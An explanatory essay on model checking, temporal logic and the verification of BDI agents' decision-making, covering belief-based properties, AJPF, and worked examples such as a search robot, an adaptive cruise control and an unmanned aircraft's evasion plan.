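# Model checking the reasoning of autonomous agents, and what it can guarantee

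## What is model checking, and what is there to check in an agent?

Model checking is an automatic method for finding out whether a computer system can ever break a stated rule. An algorithm takes a finite description of the system and a rule written in logic, and searches everything the system could do. It then either reports that the rule holds in every case or gives one case in which it fails. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France proposed the method in the early 1980s. Until then, verifying a program had mostly meant writing a mathematical proof by hand. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, recall that this worked for small programs but that proofs for large ones were too hard to construct. Model checking doesn't require anyone to write a proof, and makers of circuits, communication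 protocols and device drivers adopted it.

### Runs and properties

The finite description is a transition system, a directed graph whose nodes are the states the system can be in and whose arrows are the steps it can take. For a program, a state is the current value of every variable plus the point execution has reached. The textbook definition, from *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition relation that links a state and an action to a next state, a set of initial states, a set of atomic propositions (simple facts such as "the door is open"), and a labelling that lists which of those facts are true in each state.

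A run is a path through the graph that begins in an initial state and continues as long as possible, usually forever. When several arrows leave a state, the choice between them is nondeterministic, so the graph shows what may happen next but not how likely each option is. Modellers use nondeterminism to represent whatever they cannot predict, such as the order in which parallel processes take steps, or what a user or sensor will do.

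The rule to be checked is called the property. It is usually written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". "Always p", written □p, is true of a run if p holds in every state. "Eventually p", written ◇p, is true if p holds in at least one. The operators can be nested, so □(request → ◇answer) requires every request to be followed eventually by an answer. A formula in linear-time logic (LTL) is evaluated on each run separately, and a system satisfies it when all its runs do. Branching-time logic (CTL) also quantifies over the possible futures of a state. It can therefore express that from every reachable state *some* path leads back to the start, which no LTL formula can express.

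Writing the property down is a good part of the work, and sometimes it reveals errors before any search begins. Baier and Katoen report that when engineers formalised the requirements for part of an ISDN telephone protocol, 55% of the original informal requirements turned out to be inconsistent.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Baier and Katoen define a safety property more exactly as one where every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. For example, if a cash machine must never pay out without a PIN, a single such payout breaks the rule whatever happens next. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued in a way that satisfies it. If every waiting process must eventually get a turn, a process that has waited a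 million steps may still get one. Specifications need both kinds, since a system that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. Every linear-time property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

### A robot at a crossing

Take a warehouse robot that has to cross a lane used by forklifts. Its decision program has four states:

- *Wait*: it stands still and has no belief that the lane is clear.
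- *Ready*: it stands still and believes that the lane is clear.
- *Cross*: it is moving and believes that the lane is clear.
- *Done*: it is on the far side.

A belief here is just a statement stored in the robot's data, and it may be false. The robot starts in *Wait*. It stays there if the sensor reports an obstacle and goes to *Ready* if the sensor reports a clear lane. The only arrow from *Ready* leads to *Cross*, the only arrow from *Cross* leads to *Done*, and *Done* loops back to itself.

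The safety property □(moving → believes clear) requires that the robot never moves without believing the lane is clear. The robot moves in only one of the four states, *Cross*, and it holds that belief there, so the property is true in all runs. It would still be true if a faulty sensor sent the robot into the path of a forklift, because the formula covers only what the robot believes about the lane, not whether the lane is actually clear.

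The liveness property ◇done fails. The counterexample is

*Wait → Wait → Wait → …*

in which the sensor reports an obstacle at every step, for ever. The run is infinite, but the checker can print it in finite space as a loop.

The reader of this counterexample has to decide whether the run is realistic. One remedy is a fairness assumption, which excludes infinite runs that the designer considers unreasonable. If we assume that the sensor does not report an obstacle for ever, ◇done passes. Baier and Katoen warn that too strong an assumption also excludes runs that can occur, and so hides real failures. A sensor stuck on "obstacle" is not unusual, so the better remedy here may be to add a fifth state in which the robot gives up and calls for help.

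### How the search works

For a property of the form "p holds in every state", the algorithm is a graph search. It starts from the initial states, follows the arrows, keeps a list of the states it has visited, and tests p in each new one. If p fails in a state, the path the search took to that state is the counterexample. The running time is proportional to the number of reachable states and arrows.

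Even this simple search finds faults that people overlook. Baier and Katoen give three small processes that share a number x. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and a third sets x to 0 when it equals 200. Together they can bring x to −1, although their tests seem to keep it between 0 and 200. Suppose x is 200 and the subtracting process has just tested that x is above 0. If the third process sets x to 0 before the subtraction happens, the subtraction then makes x −1.

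Searching for a bad state is not enough to check liveness, because no single state in the robot's endless wait is wrong. The automaton method handles both safety and liveness. The checker negates the property, so that the formula describes the bad runs, and turns the negation into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite graph that reads infinite sequences of states and accepts a sequence if it passes through a marked "accepting" state infinitely often while reading it. The checker then combines the system and the automaton into one graph, whose nodes are pairs (system state, automaton state) and in which both move in step. An accepting run of the combined graph corresponds to a run of the system that breaks the property. If no such run exists, the property holds. Because the graph is finite, the checker only has to look for a reachable loop that contains an accepting state.

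For the robot, the negation of ◇done is □¬done. Its automaton needs only one state, an accepting one with an arrow back to itself that can be taken only while the robot is not done. In the combined graph, the path through *Ready* and *Cross* reaches a dead end at *Done*, but the pair containing *Wait* has an arrow to itself, and this loop is the counterexample.

*Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis's tutorial slides on checking robots, gives an example of a program that satisfies the property ◇(x = 2). The program picks x at random from 1 to 4 and then moves it one step at a time towards 2. The possible sequences of values are (2), (1, 2), (3, 2) and (4, 3, 2). The automaton for the property's negation, □(x ≠ 2), gets stuck on every one of them, so the combined graph has no accepting run. Many checkers don't build the whole graph. They advance the automaton as they explore the system's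 paths, which saves memory and can turn up a counterexample early.

Memory is the main limit on model checking, because the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the system's description. Each new variable multiplies the count by the number of values it can take. Baier and Katoen's example is a program with ten locations in its code, three true-or-false variables and five variables that range from 0 to 9, which makes 10 · 2³ · 10⁵ = 8,000,000 states. Adding fifty bits multiplies that by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Parallel components also multiply the count, so n processes with m states each can have mⁿ states together. This growth is called the state explosion. Clarke and colleagues point out that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

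Much of the field's research has gone into cases that are easier than the worst case. Baier and Katoen wrote in 2008 that checkers that store states one by one could handle 10⁸ to 10⁹ states. Symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states by compact formulas, had handled 10²⁰, and as many as 10⁴⁷⁶ for one specific problem. Partial order reduction skips orderings of independent steps that lead to the same result. Abstraction merges states that differ only in detail. If a property of all runs holds in a properly built abstract system, it also holds in the original, but a counterexample may be spurious because of the merging, so a person or tool has to replay it on the original to confirm it. Bounded model checking looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length, so it can miss longer ones. Clarke and colleagues cite a circuit with 9,510 memory elements in which it found a 37-step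 error in 69 seconds.

### Adding probabilities

A nondeterministic model includes the robot's endless wait as a possible run, without assigning it a probability. Two further models, covered in Baier and Katoen's last chapter, add probabilities to the transitions. In a Markov chain, each state has fixed probabilities for its successors. Suppose the sensor reports a clear lane with probability 0.2 at each step. Then the endless wait has probability zero, and the robot gets a clear report within ten steps with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.893. A probability-bounded property sets a threshold on such a probability, so P≥0.85[clear within ten steps] holds in this model, but P≥0.9[clear within ten steps] fails.

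A Markov decision process also allows choices. Each state may offer several actions, each with its own probabilities for the next state. The probability of an outcome depends on the policy, the rule for picking actions, so the checker computes the lowest or highest value over all policies. If the robot may consult either that sensor or a better one that reports a clear lane half the time, the probability can be anywhere between 0.893 and 0.999, and a guarantee has to use the lower number.

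### What other techniques cover

| Technique | What it examines | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and simulation | The runs that someone chose to try | A fault exists; never that none is left |
| Model checking | All runs of a finite model | The property holds in the model, or here is a counterexample |
| Program model checking | All runs of the program itself, with no separate hand-written model | The same, for the code, given the inputs it can receive |
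| Theorem proving | A logical description of the system, which may be infinite | The property follows from the description; a failed attempt settles nothing |
| Runtime monitoring | The one run that is taking place | This run has, or has not yet, broken the property |

The advantage of exhaustive search over testing is clearest for faults that depend on rare timing. Model checking found five unknown errors in a module of the controller for Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft launched in 1998. Testing missed another bug identical to one of these, and it halted the software during a flight experiment 96 million kilometres from Earth. At IBM, designers of a memory bus adapter found 24% of all defects by model checking and the rest by other methods. Simulation would most likely have missed 40% of the defects that model checking found, though that figure can only be a judgement after the fact.

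Theorem proving can cover any number of agents in a group with a single proof, whereas a model checker generally has to check three robots and four robots as separate cases. Such proofs take human labour and skill, although software now does some of the deduction. Runtime monitoring takes little computation, because a small automaton follows the actual execution without exploring the alternatives. It can detect a violation of a safety property as it happens, but not a violation of a pure liveness property, because the required event could always still happen later.

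In ordinary model checking, the model may differ from the code that later runs. Program model checking removes this weakness, but Fisher and Dennis, who use it for agents, admit that it is significantly slower.

### Agents

In this field, an agent is software that decides for itself what to do and when. Fisher, Dennis and Webster note in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that a neural network or a genetic algorithm controlling a machine can count as an agent, though the reasons for its actions are often opaque. They therefore concentrate on what they call rational agents, which have explicit reasons for their choices and should be able to explain them if necessary. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share an environment. Each has its own data and makes its own choices, and they affect one another through messages or actions. The system's state combines the states of all its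 agents, so the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of agents (the state explosion). The properties to check may also concern what an agent knows or what a group can bring about together.

The commonest design for a rational agent is the BDI model, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself, other agents and its surroundings, probably incomplete and possibly wrong. Desires are its long-term goals. Intentions are the goals that it is actively pursuing and for which it has chosen a plan. The programmer supplies the initial beliefs and a library of plans, each with a condition under which it applies. The agent then repeats a cycle:

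1. Sense: it takes in percepts, which are discrete items of information from sensors or other components, along with messages from other agents, and updates its beliefs.
2. Reason: it selects an intention to work on and, where needed, a plan for it.
3. Act: it carries out the next step of that plan, which may be an action in the world, a new goal or a change to its own beliefs.

A program of this kind is effectively a transition system. Each state consists of the agent's current beliefs, its goals, and the unfinished steps of its plans. The graph of states branches wherever the agent could receive different percepts or more than one plan applies. A checker can search this graph as long as the number of beliefs and plans stays finite. The properties being checked can refer directly to the agent's beliefs and intentions.

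Fisher and colleagues give a toy plan for the goal of eating. It applies if the agent believes that it has money and no food, and its steps are to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and record the belief that it has eaten. Consider the property that whenever the agent buys food, it believes that it has money. The plan's condition does not guarantee this, because the agent tests it only when adopting the plan, and new percepts arrive in every cycle of the walk to the shop. Unless another part of the program makes it abandon the plan, there is a run that violates the property: the agent sets out believing that it has money, receives the percept that its wallet is empty, drops the belief, and still tries to buy food at the shop. A checker can find this run without a model of the street or the shop, as it only has to allow for such a percept arriving at any time.

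## Why check the agent's reasoning and not its environment?

A checker can find the shopping agent's fault without a model of the street because the property concerns only what the agent believes and does. In 2013 Fisher and colleagues proposed verifying autonomous systems in general this way, and Dennis, Fisher and colleagues worked out the method in detail in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018). The machines they consider have two layers. They check only the upper one, a BDI agent that makes the decisions a pilot or operator would otherwise make, and not the control system below it, which reads the sensors and drives the motors.

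The properties being checked change too, from claims about the environment to claims about what the agent believes. If "bad" is an event that must not happen, the ordinary safety property is □¬bad. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". Similarly, a liveness property ◇good becomes ◇B good. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives a recent example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached the goal location. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that any guarantee therefore covers the system's decisions and not their external effects.

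An agent can also acquire a belief without checking that it is true. The shopping agent's plan ends by recording the belief that it has eaten, so ◇B eaten holds whenever the plan runs to its end, even if the food fell on the floor. To interpret a result of the form ◇B good, readers need to know how the agent came to hold the belief.

### Modelling the controller and the physics together

The established alternative is to model the agent and its environment together, as a hybrid automaton. This is a transition system in which quantities such as speed or temperature keep changing while the system stays in a state. Each state has flow conditions, which are equations for the change, and an invariant condition, which must hold for the system to stay in that state. Jump conditions set the starting values for the next state. For example, a thermostat might have a state *Heating* in which the temperature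 rises by one degree a minute, with the invariant that it is at most 22 degrees. At 22 degrees the automaton has to move to *Off*, where the temperature falls. To check such a model, an algorithm computes a region containing every value the variables can reach in a state, then uses the values at the exit as starting values for the next state.

Hybrid programs, a related notation, often have the form (ctrl; plant)\*, which means an action by the controller followed by a stretch of physics, repeated any number of times. In an example from *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2024), the physical part lets a temperature change at a given rate for up to a minute before the controller acts again. A safety claim about a hybrid program α has the form [α]P, which means that P is true in every state α can reach (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*,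 2019). P can be a physical fact, such as that two cars have not collided. Platzer (2025) writes in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* that proofs of such claims can justify the control algorithms of aircraft, cars, trains and robots, relative to a physical model.

That is more than a check of beliefs can give, so why not always do it? Dennis and colleagues have several complaints, all of which concern systems with complicated decision-making:

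- The region of values in one state depends on the values with which the system enters it, so it is generally impossible to check only some of the states. A change in one place can invalidate results about the rest.
- Automatic checking is possible only for restricted classes of hybrid automata. The class in most frequent use allows only conjunctions of linear inequalities, so a single logical decision has to become a sequence of transitions.
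- The tools cope badly with large numbers of discrete states, which is what complicated decisions produce.
- A hybrid automaton describes the machine and the world together, which makes it a poor language for implementing the software. The checker therefore examines a model of the program and not the program.

Modellers often work around this problem by replacing the decision process with a nondeterministic choice among its possible outcomes. The model can then reach states that the real decision-maker would avoid, which leads to false alarms. Dennis and colleagues describe their method as the complement of this, since it keeps the decision process and leaves out the physics.

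### Reasons for leaving the world out

Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can model the real world precisely, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. I don't think this argument alone would do much to persuade engineers, who rely on imprecise models every day and can often make them err on the safe side.

Hidden assumptions strengthen the case for checking the agent's reasoning and not its environment. A detailed simulation of a street contains many small choices, buried in code that the users of the result never read. Suppose someone proves that a delivery robot never hits a pedestrian, in a model where pedestrians never run. The conclusion is really "if pedestrians never run, the robot never hits one", but the condition is no longer visible, possibly even to the people who built the model. If the model contains almost nothing about the world, any fact that the conclusion needs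 has to be written down as a premise, where others can dispute it.

A further reason has to do with the job the agent takes over. In many of the cases that interest Dennis and colleagues, engineers already trust the control system, and the open question is whether the agent will decide as a human operator would on the same information. Fisher and colleagues observe that a safety case for an aircraft usually assumes that a pilot with adequate information will act to keep it safe, and rarely examines the pilot's choices any further. With a BDI agent, one can examine them. One can also separate an agent that chose a dangerous option unknowingly from one that knew of the danger and went ahead. Fisher and colleagues regard excluding the latter as the most crucial part of verification, and write the requirement as

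B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬Iφ

in which I stands for "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it never intends φ. The property language of their checker cannot express this directly, because B can only be applied there to a single atomic fact, and "φ eventually leads to something bad" is a compound statement about the future. A designer has to supply a ready-made fact such as "safe" and write the property about that.

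The comparison with humans also sets a higher standard than the formulas do. Fisher and colleagues count a person's behaviour as safe if the person has considered all the accessible information and then competently made the safest decision. We don't consider it safe for a driver to pull out without checking the mirror, even if the driver sincerely believes that nothing is coming.

### Every combination of percepts

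Even with the world left out, the agent needs percepts to react to. Without them, a check of a search robot would cover only the case in which it sees nobody. Dennis and colleagues therefore go through the program to find which percepts could reach the agent. Each time the agent requests percepts during the check, the environment model supplies an arbitrary selection of them, and the checker explores every selection.

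In a later paper, Dennis illustrates this with an agent that has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow the path if it believes there is a path. The property to check is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. Each percept may be present or absent, which makes four cases. If the programmer has mistakenly given the path-following plan priority, the property fails only when there is both an obstacle and a path. Dennis reports that errors of this kind, where the programmer has not properly specified what to do when several things happen at once, are typical of what the method detects.

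She calls such an environment model an unstructured abstraction. Nothing connects the agent's actions with its next percepts, so after an order to move, the position report may or may not change, and the check covers both successful and failed actions. Because the model over-approximates the world, a safety property that holds under all these sequences of percepts also holds under those that really occur. Some of the sequences are absurd. For example, Dennis and colleagues checked an adaptive cruise control against reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time. They add that it is debatable whether this goes beyond reality, since a broken sensor might send such reports.

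Checking every combination of percepts takes a lot of computation. With *n* percepts that can each be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations at every step. The cruise control has four percepts, which gives 16 combinations per step and 4,096 sequences after three steps. Excluding some combinations saves time but reintroduces an assumption about the world.

The percepts are also restricted in some ways. In their study of satellites, Dennis and colleagues treated reasoning as instantaneous and let percepts change only when the agent acted. Their check would miss a fault that appears only when new information arrives while the agent is deliberating. They also listed the percepts by hand, so forgetting one would leave a set of cases unchecked.

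Liveness properties tend to fail under arbitrary percepts, for the same reason that the warehouse robot can wait for ever. The remedy is to write the missing assumptions into the property, where a reader can see them. For example, if the satellite always eventually receives a plan when it requests one, and executing a plan always leads it to believe it is in position, then it eventually believes it is holding that position.

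### Believing there is no danger

Dennis and colleagues paraphrase □B¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but those words describe a different formula, □¬B bad. The two formulas differ when the agent has no opinion about danger, because it then believes neither that something bad is happening nor that it isn't.

Suppose two robots drive across the forklift lane without ever reading their sensors, although forklifts may come at any time. One has no beliefs about danger, and the other has a fixed belief in its data that there is no danger.

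| Formula | Meaning | Never looks, no belief | Never looks, fixed belief in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| □¬bad | Nothing bad ever happens | Fails | Fails |
| □B¬bad | The agent always believes that nothing bad is happening | Fails | Passes |
| □¬B bad | The agent never believes that something bad is happening | Passes | Passes |
| □(bad → ◇B bad) | If something bad happens, the agent eventually believes it | Fails | Fails |

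If an agent's beliefs are consistent, □B¬bad (it always believes that bad is false) implies □¬B bad (it never believes that bad is true). The converse is false, because the robot with no beliefs satisfies the second formula but not the first. Even the first can be satisfied by an agent that believes ¬bad regardless of the evidence.

Excluding both robots requires adding the property in the last row. Fisher and colleagues ask for it in the case of a satellite that has to stay on a path. If the satellite leaves the path, it must eventually recognise that it has. The addition is strong because, together with □¬B bad, it implies □¬bad, the claim about the world that the method was meant to avoid. If something bad happened, the agent would eventually believe it, which □¬B bad rules out.

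This noticing property has two parts. The sensors must deliver the percept when the event occurs, □(bad → ◇P(bad)), where P(bad) means that the percept "bad" is present in the agent's environment. The agent must then turn the percept into a belief, □(P(bad) → ◇B bad). The checker can test the second part, and both of the robots that never look would fail it. Fisher and colleagues leave the first part to a separate analysis of the sensors. Noticing the event "eventually" may be good enough for the satellite, because it can return to its path. But a robot that notices the forklift after the collision also satisfies the formula, so at the crossing the robot must form the belief before it moves.

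An agent that does look creates another difficulty. If every percept can arrive, a report of danger can arrive, and a properly working agent will then believe it. Neither □B¬bad nor □¬B bad can hold for such an agent when "bad" is something it learns from its sensors. Fisher and colleagues run into this with the satellite, since they cannot prove that it always believes itself to be on the path. What they can prove is that when it believes it has left the path, it will form the intention to return. For the cruise control, Dennis and colleagues checked

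□(A accelerate → B safe)

where A marks an action the agent has just taken. Whenever the car accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. This seems to me a better expression of the proposal than the general formulas are. It concerns a choice, it requires a positive belief and not just the absence of a worrying one, and it can be true whatever the sensors report. A fixed belief in safety would still satisfy it, so the noticing property remains necessary.

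### A search robot on nine squares

Dennis and colleagues' simplest example shows the whole method, from beliefs to a conclusion about the world. A robot searches a collapsed building, represented as a 3-by-3 grid, for a buried human. Its sensors can detect the human only in its own square. The robot picks an unchecked square, goes there, marks it as empty if it sees nobody, and picks another. It stops when it believes it has found the human or that the whole area is empty. The only percept is that the robot sees a human, and at each request the environment model either supplies this percept or doesn't.

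They checked two properties of the robot's beliefs:

1. Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty: □(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty)).
2. If the robot never believes that it sees the human, then for each of the nine squares it will at some time believe that it is there: (□¬B human) ⇒ ◇B at(0,0) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2).

Dennis and colleagues print one version of the second property with brackets that make □ apply to the entire implication, but in the commands they gave to a theorem prover it applies only to the condition. The wider reading would be false, because a robot that sees nobody in its first square and finds the human in its second will stop there, without visiting the other seven.

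So far nothing follows about any actual human. For that, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

- *Correct sensors*: at all times, the robot believes it sees the human if and only if they are in the same square.
- *Correct movement*: at all times, the robot believes it is in a square if and only if it is there.
- *A stationary human*: there is one square in which the human always is.

It follows that the robot eventually finds the human, meaning that the two are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the human. Let *h* be the human's square. If the robot ever believes it sees the human, they are in the same square, because its sensors are assumed to be correct, and the conclusion holds. Suppose instead that it never believes this. By the second property, it eventually believes it is at *h*. Its movement is also assumed to be correct, so it really is at *h*, and so is the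 human, who never leaves. Because its sensors are correct, the robot then believes it sees the human, which is a contradiction. Dennis and colleagues used the prover to confirm this argument automatically for the nine squares.

If the human can move, the step "and the human is there too" fails, because the robot may reach *h* when the human is somewhere else. Suppose the robot searches row by row. It has finished the top row and is in the left-hand square of the middle row when the human walks from the bottom right corner up the right-hand column to the top. The robot checks the remaining squares, finds nobody, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. Its sensors and motors have worked perfectly, and both checked properties are true of this run.

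Writing the assumptions down also exposes a smaller problem. The robot's plans record the belief "I am at this square" just before they order the move. If the move takes any time, the belief is briefly false, so the assumption of correct movement, which is supposed to hold at all times, fails even with perfect motors. One way to repair the proof is to require only that the robot arrives before it next consults its sensors. This mismatch would be much harder to spot in a large simulation of the robot.

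### What if the beliefs are false?

The main objection is that many accidents come from false beliefs, and checking an agent's reasoning doesn't rule these accidents out. The project description *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* cites the crash of Air France flight 447, in which the only mechanical problem was a temporary malfunction of the speed sensors. A faulty sensor could likewise send the warehouse robot in front of a forklift, even though the robot passes its check. Fisher and colleagues accept this consequence. If the search robot's sensors miss a survivor under the rubble, they do not call the system incorrect, because it made the best decisions it could with the information it had. That may be the right way to assign blame, but it means that a system judged correct can still fail to find survivors.

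They reply by dividing the work. One analysis establishes whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, and another how accurate those beliefs are. Specialists in control and sensing prove the physical facts by their own methods, and explicit assumptions link the results, as in the search example.

The cruise control example lets us test this reply against a real proof about physics. Loos and colleagues had used a hybrid program to show that cars do not collide if they obey a simple rule. A formula uses the cars' positions and speeds, their braking and acceleration limits and the reaction time to determine whether the car behind is at a safe distance. If it is, that car may accelerate; otherwise it must brake, unless it is already standing still. Dennis and colleagues' agent also has goals of its own, such as driving at the speed limit, and their check shows that these goals never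 make it accelerate unless it believes that it is safe to do so. They assume that the belief "safe" agrees with the formula.

However, the checked property doesn't quite match what the physical proof requires. The proof requires the car to brake when the distance is unsafe, but the property only forbids it to accelerate, so a car that held its speed would satisfy the property. The agent does have a plan for braking when it loses the belief "safe", and Dennis later checked that a car that has once believed itself safe will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. But "eventually" sets no deadline, and the physical proof relies on a maximum reaction time. Dennis acknowledges that the checker's property language cannot express time limits. The work can still be divided this way, but someone has to compare the two theorems condition by condition.

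The assumptions are a harder problem. "Correct sensors" requires the robot's sensors to be right at every moment, so if they miss one human, the assumption is false and the theorem guarantees nothing. Dennis and colleagues think it highly probable that nobody can guarantee correct sensor data. They would like to prove probabilistic statements instead, for example that an agent whose sensors and actions are each 98% reliable has a 97% chance of never believing itself to be in a bad state, though this would still be a result about what the agent believes, not about the state it is actually in.

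A rival answer puts belief and physics into the same logic. In *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, Martins, Platzer and Leite argue that a realistic model of aircraft and similar systems has to include the beliefs they act on, which may be noisy or wrong ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). In slides for the project, Platzer and Martins describe an altitude controller. The perceived altitude exceeds the real one by less than ε, and the controller acts at least once in every period T. It descends, at speed 1, only if it believes that the perceived altitude is greater than T + ε. With T = 2 and ε = 5, it needs a reading above 7 to descend. At a reading of 8, the real altitude is above 3, and after the aircraft descends two units it is still above 1. The theorem is that the real altitude always stays above zero, although the controller never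 knows it exactly.

This still assumes that errors are smaller than ε, but that is far easier to meet than an assumption of no error at all. Dennis and colleagues could use the same assumption. The component that computes "safe" for the cruise control could subtract a margin for sensor error, and the check of the agent would not change. Their reply is therefore a good one for errors that someone can bound. A sensor that fails altogether is outside any such bound, and no check of the agent's choices makes up for it.

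The division between reasoning and environment works least well when the agent infers a false belief from true percepts. When the human walks round the search robot, every percept is true, but the robot wrongly concludes that the area is empty because its program assumes that a square once found empty stays empty. The check was supposed to examine the agent's reasoning, but arbitrary percepts cannot reveal this flaw because the environment model contains only reports of a human, not an actual one. To find it, the verifier would have to add a moving human to the model, or question whether the premise that the human stays still is true of earthquake survivors.

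## How does a model checker explore an agent program?

Dennis and colleagues checked the search robot, the satellite and the cruise control with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a program model checker for BDI agents. AJPF builds the graph of the agent's states itself by running the agent's program. Where the program could continue in several ways, AJPF follows one and later returns to try the others. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) explains how the system works and why it is slow.

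### Running a program in every possible way

An agent in a BDI language such as Gwendolen needs an interpreter, which in AJPF is a Java program that reads the agent's plans and carries out its reasoning cycle. Java programs run on a virtual machine, which executes their instructions one at a time. Java PathFinder (JPF), a general model checker for Java, replaces the usual virtual machine with one that can save the complete state of a running program and restore it later. A check then goes as follows:

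1. The interpreter runs one reasoning cycle of one agent.
2. When the agent requests percepts, the environment model picks a set of them at random. In an ordinary run that would be the end of the matter. JPF saves the state at this point, continues with one possible set, and comes back later for each of the others.
3. At the end of the cycle, AJPF looks in the agent's data to find out which of the beliefs, goals and actions named in the property hold at this moment.
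4. It uses the answers to advance the automaton for the negated property by one step.
5. If the program and the automaton have been in this pair of states before, JPF backtracks to the latest choice that still has an untried option. If the path has closed a loop through an accepting state, AJPF reports it as a counterexample.

When there are several agents, JPF also explores the different orders in which they can take their turns. Each random choice has to be from a short list, because if the environment model drew a random decimal number, the search would split into as many as 2⁶⁴ branches.

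AJPF normally checks the agent's data only at the end of a cycle, which keeps the graph small. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues warn in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* that users must therefore avoid properties that depend on what happens within a cycle. If an agent adopts a false belief and drops it before the cycle ends, the checker does not detect it.

The search also depends on recognising states it has already visited. An interpreter that counted its own cycles would never be in the same state twice, so the search would not end. Programmers can mark such counters for JPF to ignore. They also have to store sets in a fixed order, or JPF will treat the beliefs {a, b} and {b, a} as two different states. For an agent that picks up a block, Bordini and colleagues report that plain JPF visited 11,080 states in seven minutes, whereas AJPF visited 11 in four seconds. They attribute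 most of the difference to treating stretches of the interpreter's code as single steps, so that JPF doesn't try every way of interleaving them with the environment's code.

### The property language

Properties are linear-time formulas built from five kinds of basic statement, in which *a* is an agent and *f* a single fact or action:

| Formula | True in a state if |
|---|---|
| B(a, f) | *f* follows from *a*'s beliefs, by the inference procedure of *a*'s programming language |
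| G(a, f) | *f* is among *a*'s goals |
| I(a, f) | *f* is among *a*'s goals and *a* has selected a plan for it |
| A(a, f) | the last action that changed the environment was *f*, and *a* performed it |
| P(f) | *f* is a percept that is true in the environment, whether or not any agent has received it |

Users can combine these with "not", "or" and two temporal operators. "φ until ψ" requires ψ to become true at some point and φ to hold in every state before then. "Release" is its dual, and □ and ◇ can be defined from the two. There is no operator for "in the next state", partly because it is unclear what should count as the next step of a BDI program. Users also cannot express a property about what one robot believes another robot believes, because B applies only to single facts.

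A(a, f) stays true until some agent acts again, so the cruise control's property, □(A accelerate → B safe), requires the car to believe that it is safe when it accelerates and to keep believing this in every later state the checker examines until the next action.

One of the properties that Dennis and colleagues checked comes from a program in which a manager agent offers tasks to other agents:

□(G(ag2, g) → ◇A(ag2, g))

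In plain English, whenever agent 2 has the goal *g*, it will eventually carry out the action *g*. A second example concerns an unmanned aircraft, *ua*:

□(P(collision) → ◇A(ua, evade))

The property "whenever the aircraft is on a collision course, it will eventually take evasive action" fails if the radar can miss the other aircraft. If B(ua, collision) replaces P(collision), the property requires evasion only when the aircraft believes that a collision is coming, so a radar fault no longer makes it fail.

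In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster checked the version with B, but they print it without the □ at the front. Read literally, that formula concerns only the first state of each run, in which the aircraft doesn't yet believe anything about a collision, so it would be true of any program. Their explanation in words makes clear that they meant to include the □. If the formula given to a checker had the same mistake, the program would pass, but the result would show nothing about how it behaves.

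### One plan and two percepts

The aircraft's program is short enough to trace by hand. It begins with the goal of flying and has three plans. Two of them get it into the air, where it records the belief "airborne", and the third is

`+collision : {B airborne} ← evade`

A Gwendolen plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger here is `+collision`, the event of acquiring the belief "collision". The plan applies only when the guard, in braces, is true, which here means that the agent believes it is airborne. The body lists the plan's steps, here the single action `evade`.

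Dennis and colleagues also have a larger version of the program, with a percept "landing" for when the aircraft reaches its destination. Suppose we add that percept to the small program, with the plan

`+landing : {B airborne} ← land, −airborne`

where `−airborne` removes the belief. To keep the trace short, suppose that the two percepts can arrive only once, just after take-off, that "collision" disappears once the aircraft has evaded, and that the interpreter completes the landing plan first if both plans are waiting. The property is that whenever the aircraft believes there will be a collision, it eventually evades.

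The automaton for the negated property has two states. It can remain in its starting state whatever happens. It can move to its accepting state when the aircraft believes there will be a collision, and can stay there only as long as the last action is not an evasion. Two yes-or-no percepts give four branches:

| Percepts | The agent | The automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Flies on; its state repeats | Stays in the starting state |
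| Collision | Believes it is airborne, so it evades | Cannot remain in the accepting state |
| Landing | Lands and drops the belief "airborne" | Stays in the starting state |
| Both | Lands and drops the belief "airborne"; the guard on evasion is now false | Stays in the accepting state for ever |

The last branch is the counterexample. The aircraft knows about the other aircraft but does not evade it, because it no longer believes it is in the air when it reaches the evasion plan. If the interpreter handled the collision first, the aircraft would evade and then land, and all four branches would pass.

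### Could testing do the same job?

Two tests, each with only one of the percepts, would run both plans from beginning to end and miss the fault. A third test would catch it, so a program this small doesn't need a model checker. But real agents have more plans, and they usually try another plan when one fails.

In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) counted the possible runs of a BDI agent. For example, a goal might have two plans, each consisting of one action that may succeed or fail. If the agent gives up after a failure, there are two successful runs and two failed ones. If it tries the other plan, there are four successful runs, because either plan may work at once or after the other has failed, and two failed runs, because the plans can fail in either order.

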